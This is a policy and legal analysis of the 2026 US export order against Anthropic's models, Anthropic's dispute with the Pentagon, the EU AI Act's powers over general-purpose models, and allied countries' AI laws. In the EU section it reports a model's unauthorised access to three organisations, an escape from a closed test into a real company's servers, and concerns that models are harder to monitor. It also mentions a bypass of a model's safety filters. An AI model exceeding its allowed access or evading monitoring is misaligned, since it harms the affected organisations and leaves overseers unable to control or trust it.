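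The table applies these definitions to some possible users, on the assumption that using a hosted model counts as receiving it.

| User | How the rules would treat access |
|---|---|
| A Canadian programmer working in Canada | Export to Canada |
| An Indian citizen on a work visa in Seattle | Deemed export to India |
| An Indian citizen with permanent residence in Seattle | No export |
| An American citizen visiting Paris | Possibly an export to France, because the model's answers leave the country |

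The last case shows why the order was hard to apply. Anthropic described it as a ban on foreign nationals, which would leave the American in Paris free to use the model. But the letter required a licence for exports generally, and whether something counts as an export can depend on the destination as well as the recipient's nationality.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the act and section 744.22(b) of the regulations. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains what each permits.

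Section 4817(b)(1) allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model with exceptional hacking ability fits that description reasonably well, but there is a procedural difficulty. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they understood section 4817 to require before the department identifies a technology as emerging. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked on what basis he could skip that process.

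Section 744.22(b) is much faster. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give such a finding some factual basis. But the provision is about particular countries and uses, and the firm says Lutnick's decision to apply it to every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, is unprecedented.

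The department seems to be using each provision to make up for the other's weakness. Section 744.22(b) allows it to act quickly but not worldwide, while section 4817 covers a broad subject but, on the House members' reading, requires a slow process. A court would have to decide whether the department can rely on section 744.22(b) for speed and section 4817 for breadth.

BIS regularly uses is-informed letters to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that these letters usually concern specific buyers and often precede public rules. The June order was new because it was so broad and because it applied to a service that people were already using.

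### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Everything so far assumes that a Fable 5 user who asks a question receives something the law controls. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Export law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them and would have little effect on the public. That part of the order was probably lawful if the department had validly made the model a controlled item.

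Access is much harder to treat as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS similarly explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

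Congress seems to have read the law similarly. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent the letter, and Mayer Brown argues that it would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority. The bill is useful but not decisive evidence, because one chamber's vote does not settle what an earlier law means and legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

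The government's best argument is that a rival lab can acquire some of a model's ability without the weights by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese labs do this. On that view, giving access to a model slowly exports the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the human-readable source code. By the same logic, the chance that someone will distil a model should not bring its answers under the rule.

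The comparison is imperfect because a distiller wants the model's abilities and doesn't need to reconstruct its code. But distillation also takes a great many queries, so the risk would more easily justify limits on bulk use, or a ban on named labs, than a ban on ordinary foreign users, such as a French accountant asking about a spreadsheet.

Another argument avoids the problem of access, because Fable's answers do reach the user. An answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the argument would support a ban on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. If Fable's filters stop the dangerous answers, ordinary foreign users receive nothing controlled,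 and a blanket ban has to rest on the chance that the filters will fail. Amazon's report therefore mattered legally as well as technically, and the two sides disagreed about how much it had shown.

Anthropic might have had another defence in section 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software from the regulations. But this defence would have been hard to combine with the stronger argument about access, because Anthropic would have had to claim both that it had distributed the model to the public and that its customers had never received it.

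As the law is now written, the worldwide ban on access looks more likely unlawful than lawful. BIS can change its reading of its own rules, but an unexplained letter to one company is a poor way to reverse a position that a whole industry relies on. No court has decided the question, and judges often defer to the executive on national security.

It is not clear that other laws would have worked better. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the emergency-powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. As Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could also have published a temporary entry on its control list describing the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would have known whether its models were covered.

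### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government had tried once before to apply export controls to AI models, using a very different method. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned chips but also controlled model weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* sets out the rule's terms.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic |
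|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | Weights of models above a compute threshold | Two named models, including their use on Anthropic's servers |
| Companies covered | All | Anthropic |
| Places covered | No exports to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia; elsewhere abroad, storage only by companies from 18 allied countries or the US, in secure data centres | Everywhere |
| Openly published weights | Exempt | Not at issue |
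| Form | Published regulation | Confidential letter without reasons |
| Outcome | Abandoned in May 2025 | Withdrawn after 18 days |

The rule would have stopped a company from copying a powerful model's weights to a data centre in China, but a person in Paris could still have used a model hosted in Virginia, because the weights would have stayed there. Lutnick's letter covered such use. The rule applied to more companies than the letter but controlled fewer activities, and developers could read it and prepare.

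The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", and would not enforce it. It promised a simpler replacement. Thirteen months later, no control on weights was in force. The department had no ready-made rule for frontier models, so it improvised with a letter.

### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the order's harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

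Legion mainly claims that the department exceeded its powers. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion cites the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law in its complaint, and bases its interest in the case on a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also argues that the models or their answers are protected informational materials.

A week later the government withdrew the controls. No ruling in the case had been reported by early December, and there may never be one, because courts often dismiss challenges to orders that have been withdrawn. Legion could argue that the department might impose such controls again. Lutnick's reservation of rights in the 26 June letter would support that argument, although the letter no longer has any effect. The broadest reading of BIS's power therefore remains untested.

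### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes most of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its contractual limits and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are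 hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, so two courts have heard the dispute.

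The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the statute at issue in the case, was unlawful. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, and its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running in military systems, did not hold up. The court said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

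The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, reviewing it under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk in military systems, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model that had more than once blocked tasks for government users. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for regulation. The judge in California had viewed a similar incident at a civilian agency less severely, noting that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

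The exclusion from military work therefore still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

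### A security risk or pressure on a disliked company

The government says it issued the June order because it faced a real danger and Anthropic would not act. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Semafor reports that companies besides Amazon had raised warnings.

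Two later events support this account. The department dropped the controls as soon as Anthropic had a fix and had made its commitments, which an agency that only wanted to hurt the company would not have done. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), though OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon.

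The opposing view is that the administration used a minor flaw as an excuse to punish Anthropic. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. The government reportedly had no plans to put the same controls on other models with similar hacking ability, and Anthropic's tests suggest that such models were easy to find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the administration's fraught relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked.

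Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave the fullest official account at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred to CAISI. He gave no findings or dates, so his answer does not show that anyone in government had independently tested the bypass before Lutnick signed the letter.

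Kessler also confirmed that the order did not go through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. That may be correct for the regulation BIS used, but it does not answer the House members' question about section 4817. The lack of a review also slightly weakens both accounts of the motive. A review would have tested the security case before the order took effect, and without one there is no sign that the Pentagon formally took part in the decision.

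The available evidence suggests that worry about the bypass was only part of the reason for the order. Officials probably did worry about it, since they had spent the spring preparing for models of this kind. But an American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one, so the worry does not explain why the order banned only foreigners. Transformer argues that officials wanted the model offline for everyone and knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. If so, export law was the most readily available tool that did not require the company's consent.

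Hostility towards Anthropic may explain why the administration used that tool only three days after the launch. The California ruling makes this more plausible, because it found retaliation by the president and the Pentagon four months earlier. But it made no finding about the Commerce Department, and the appeals court saw even the Pentagon's conduct differently. Publishing the evaluation, with the technical details removed, would help settle the question more than any further testimony.

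### What a developer can prepare

The same could happen to other developers. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they do not follow the route in the executive order. Developers that prepare can shorten the outage and reduce the damage, but they cannot prevent such a letter.

The most valuable preparation a developer can make is to know who its users are. To serve only the people an order permits, it needs each user's citizenship, permanent residence status and current location. Checking these for a free consumer product would be expensive and intrusive, and many people would reasonably refuse. Checks are more realistic for business customers, who could certify which of their staff are US persons and restrict a sensitive model to them. The June relief was also granted by organisation. A developer that can give officials a list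 of verified customers and what each one protects has a better chance of restoring access early for the important ones.

If Transformer is right about the motive, checks would have a limited effect, because officials who want a model offline for everyone might respond to a partial shutdown with a wider order. Making those officials ask openly for what they want and find a legal basis for it would still help.

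Developers also need to plan for their own staff. The order locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of both models for two weeks, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A company should know in advance which safety and security engineers could keep working, and make sure they can repair a filter without the colleagues who are locked out.

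A staged shutdown needs separate switches for each model and each way of reaching it, including the company's own apps, its programming interface, the cloud companies that resell the model, and internal tools. Because an is-informed letter takes effect immediately, the developer has to cut off everyone first. It then moves traffic to an older model where customers have agreed to that, and restores access group by group as it confirms who may lawfully have it. The developer should rehearse separately for cloud resellers. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it could restore its own products that day but could only promise Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers that access would return as quickly as possible.

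Developers should prepare a file of evidence before launch. Anthropic needed about two weeks to establish and publish a full comparison with other models. A company that has already tested its rivals' models on the same hacking tasks could determine within a day whether a reported bypass adds anything new. Because there are no published legal criteria for getting a model back, the developer should also put the House members' questions to the department in writing on the first evening: when officials first raised the concern, whether they shared the facts, what would lead them to lift the order, and who decides.

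Customers need warning both in the contract and when a model is withdrawn. The terms of service should allow for suspension under a government order and state whether the developer will refund fees or supply a substitute. The notice of withdrawal should name every affected model and endpoint, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model under different names, and some software switches to the newest version automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises customers to identify every tool that could call a restricted model, directly or indirectly, and to record when they stopped using it. It also warns against moving work to another model without checking that privacy rules and promises to clients allow it. For example, a law firm using Legion's software might have promised its clients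 that their documents would go only to a named model.

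## Placing a model on the European Union market

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can release a model without prior permission. It tests the model itself, decides that the risks are acceptable, and starts selling. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate after release, and to fine the developer or have the model taken off the market. The Act set out the removal power and developers' duties two years before the power could be used. The United States has also taken a model off the market, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no reasons and took effect immediately.

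The heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", usually models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the main duties for models remain. The biggest changes concern AI systems, the products that companies build on models.

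### What the act requires, in order

A developer's first duty is to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. A company that has planned a large training run usually knows this at the start, so the duty can arise before the model exists. The developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

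A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation available for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the AI Act, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why.

Every general-purpose developer also owes some basic paperwork, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

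- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing, selling or using it;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

A serious incident includes one person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the AI system's malfunction caused it only indirectly. California defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly.

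These duties depend on "placing on the market", which the act defines as first supplying a model in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A release can therefore count even if the public cannot use the model. For example, a developer that gives a model to a European bank for security work has probably placed it on the market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, but the leading companies replace their best models so quickly that this grace period covers few of the current ones.

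### What the Code of Practice adds

The act does not define "adequate" security or specify which evaluations reflect the state of the art. The Code of Practice sets out procedures for both. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

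A signatory to the third chapter first writes a safety framework. The framework must define risk tiers by what a model can do, describe the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the signatory's models will reach tiers they have not yet reached. The signatory also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Because the developer chooses the tiers and makes that judgement, the code governs how it reaches a decision more than what it decides.

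The second document, the model report, covers a single model. It describes the model's abilities, expected uses, risk assessment and safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report, while the public gets at most a summary.

The table applies the act's and the code's deadlines to an imaginary release on 1 September 2027.

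| Date | Step | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer commits to a training run that will cross the threshold | – |
| By 15 March | Notify the Commission | Act |
| By 12 April | Adopt the safety framework, then give the AI Office access within five business days | Code |
| Before 1 September | Appoint a representative; finish the evaluations and the full risk assessment | Act and code |
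| 1 September | Release the model and deliver the model report | Code |
| By 22 September | Deliver the full report, if the developer sent an interim one at release and the AI Office accepts that it acted in good faith | Code |
| By 1 March 2028 | Update the report, if the model is still among the developer's most capable | Code |

This calendar doesn't require the provider to wait for an answer from the Commission before releasing the model. The AI Office might not read the full model report until after the first customers have used the model.

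The code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. The second exception is generous, because few organisations can test a frontier model. Even so, the code requires more outside testing than California or New York does.

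The code replaces the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, counted from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025, according to the Commission's list. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

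A developer can legally refuse to sign the code, but it still has the same duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, suggests that the AI Office expects developers either to sign or to comply with the three chapters another way. Signing gives a developer a modest advantage if it is fined, because the Commission must take its commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. But signing does not fully protect a developer, because under the act only a formal European technical standard creates a legal presumption of compliance.

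### The powers that began in August 2026

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for models, and it does so through its AI Office. The table shows the Commission's powers and whether it had publicly used them by 6 December 2026.

| Power | Conditions | Used? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | The information must be necessary for checking compliance | Yes, since 24 August |
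| Obtain access to the model, including source code, and evaluate it (Article 92) | The information already supplied is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult a board of member states | None announced |
| Require safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93) | The measure must be necessary and appropriate | None announced |
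| Fine the developer (Article 101) | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond to preliminary findings | None announced |

Article 92 contains no pre-release stage, and another article excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) goes further than Article 92 in describing the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. The omnibus provides for outside assessment of certain high-risk AI systems before sale, but that applies to the product, not the underlying model.

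Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to meet the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can demand better safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition. Read literally, Article 93 therefore requires less proof to remove a model than to demand better safeguards. However, EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a recall without an evaluation would be difficult to defend unless the danger were urgent.

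The article uses the word "requesting" for these measures, but a developer that ignores a request can be fined. The act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also ends existing use. The developer of a hosted model could do either by cutting off access for European customers. That would leave users elsewhere unaffected, unlike the American order of June.

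A developer can try to settle first by offering to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department had no comparable legal form.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion, far more than California can seek for a violation. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, it would be three-quarters of annual turnover. The act caps fines for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but only in the article on AI systems, so a start-up that trained a frontier model would have to rely on the general rule that fines must be proportionate.

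The AI Office has stronger investigative tools for AI systems than for models. Where one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the omnibus gives the office almost exclusive responsibility for supervising the product. The office can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Under the articles on models, it has none of these tools and relies on information and access that the developer supplies.

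### What the Commission has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, three weeks after its powers began. Tech commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed them that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler.

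The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus's new rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. The article on models does not distinguish simple requests from others. It requires that a developer "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine one that does not, so a developer would be unwise to treat the title as permission not to answer.

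OpenAI and Anthropic faced closer questions because of the summer's incidents, which included the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the act, which is consistent with Benifei's complaint if the notification came after the blog post.

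On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for these companies to get their models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

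The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

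### Whether the act reaches a model that escapes during testing

An investigation would have to show that the incidents fall outside Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market. Both companies' incidents occurred during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers them, and lawyers told the press in October that it may not.

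The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product in its intended setting, so it is hard to apply to an escape from a closed test, even one in which the model broke into a real company's servers.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This reading gives effect to the word "development", but it is hard to reconcile with the exemption if the model had never been on sale, because the act would then regulate an activity it exempts.

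The case therefore depends largely on which models were involved and when. The exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it does not protect further testing of a model that Europeans can already use. Cornelißen notes that the Commission has declined to say which model versions are available in the EU. If the agents ran on a model already on sale there, the case against the companies is fairly straightforward. If they ran only on unreleased models, the companies have the stronger argument, and EU law has a gap where some of the worst accidents may happen.

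The code could narrow that gap for signatories, since they agree to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the code is a way to show compliance with the act, so it cannot extend the act to activities that lawmakers excluded.

### Delayed launches and the right of appeal

Critics usually object that these rules will make companies launch late in Europe, or not at all, and the rules do give companies a reason to do so. A developer has to complete the evaluations, find outside testers, appoint a representative and write the report before its first European sale. The maximum fine also depends on worldwide turnover, however small the European business is. If a company makes a tenth of its sales in Europe, a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover would equal 30% of its European revenue. Such a company might reasonably launch elsewhere first and wait to see how the AI Office treats others.

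The documented delays, however, mostly come from laws other than the AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that handled images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute was over data protection rules. Apple held back its AI features from the EU that summer, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Both decisions came a year before the AI Act's duties for models began. Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of the American export order.

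This evidence is incomplete, because a company that skips Europe without announcing it leaves little public record. But the extra work for a large American developer is smaller than it looks, because it already evaluates its models, publishes system cards and maintains a framework for California, which it can extend to cover the European code, as OpenAI has done.

Defenders of the act reply that it applies published standards and that developers can appeal. Both claims are partly true. The duties, powers and maximum fines are public, whereas the American review's threshold is classified. The act also applies a separate product-safety regulation that entitles a developer to written reasons, information about its remedies and normally at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

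Some of the standards are still vague. Nobody has yet tested in court how serious a concern must be before the Commission can order safeguards, or what counts as adequate security for a model's weights. The first few decisions will clarify these standards more than the legal text does, but the companies that receive them will have had no earlier decisions to guide them.

An appeal also helps a company much more against a fine than against a withdrawal. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a company that wins gets its money back. A company can challenge a withdrawal in the EU courts too, but the model stays off the market in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. The company may replace the model within months, so winning two years later would be of little use.

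Other critics think the Commission is too timid. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where justified, to remove models from the market and impose fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

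The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a model, and confidential tips from whistleblowers. These channels will mostly bring in information after a model is on sale, which may be too late if the model's main danger is its ability to find software flaws. An earlier deadline for the model report, for instance two weeks before release, would help and would not require the Commission to approve anything.

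## Rules in other allied countries, and their access to American models

The European Union can order a model removed from its market. America's other close allies have weaker laws or none, and South Korea's law is the strongest among them.

### What the laws allow

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose system passes the act's compute threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, inspect the company and order it to stop or correct the violation.

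The act requires no approval before release. An order to correct a violation might keep a model off the market if the developer had skipped its risk assessment, but it would be much harder to stop a developer that did the assessment and then released a dangerous model. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The act's compute threshold also excludes most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

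Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 mainly encourages the development and use of AI. It set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires companies to cooperate with government measures. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance, but the act has no penalties, so a developer can refuse to show them a model.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a halt to a "high-impact" system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Australia consulted in 2024 on mandatory guardrails that would have covered general-purpose models. In its national plan of December 2025, it chose to rely on existing laws instead and promised a safety institute.

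| Country | See a model before release | Delay a release | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | By agreement; the ministry also receives developers' safety results | No | Can order a company to end a breach of the act, but has no express power over the model |
| Japan | By agreement | No | No |
| United Kingdom (November 2026) | By agreement | No | No |
| Canada (end of 2025) | By agreement | No | No |
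| Australia (end of 2025) | By agreement | No | No |

The table covers only laws written for AI. A government might still act against a model under data protection or consumer law.

### Britain's promised bill

Before taking office, Britain's governing Labour Party pledged in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary that summer, had said a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results. Two years later there was still no bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) notes that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 covered cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition but omitted a standalone AI bill.

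The summer's incidents made ministers more willing to legislate but did not bring them to agree on what to do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

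In mid-October the government then tried to get some of these powers by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of the move, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The powers would depend on who uses a model, so a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model.

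That would greatly extend British power, but the clause as Smith describes it would do little for testing before release, because a developer normally becomes a supplier after its model is on sale. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's oversight of AI. These include the lack of a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee praises UK AISI's work but stresses that the institute is not a regulator. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when the government and a company disagree about its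 safety. Its recommendations, which do not bind the government, include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

### Germany's new institute

Germany has a new AI safety institute, but the scope of its work is still unsettled. The EU's AI Act limits that scope, because only the European Commission can enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. The institute could not use the act to demand a model from OpenAI or order one off the market.

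The institute could negotiate its own agreements with developers, as UK AISI has done, but it would be asking the same few companies for the same scarce early access. Under the act, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the institute took that role, its testers would have legal authority that their British counterparts lack, but they would be working on the Commission's cases and timetable.

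An institute that tested AI models only for hacking ability could build on Germany's existing cybersecurity agency and start fairly quickly. But it would leave the risks of biological weapons and loss of control to the AI Office, which has to cover them for the whole EU.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Better domestic laws would only partly help all these governments get early access to leading models. Most of those models are American, so an ally gets early access only if the developer is willing and the US government does not object. An ally may want access to judge whether a model is safe, or to find and fix flaws in its own networks before attackers do. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos was mostly about access for finding and fixing flaws.

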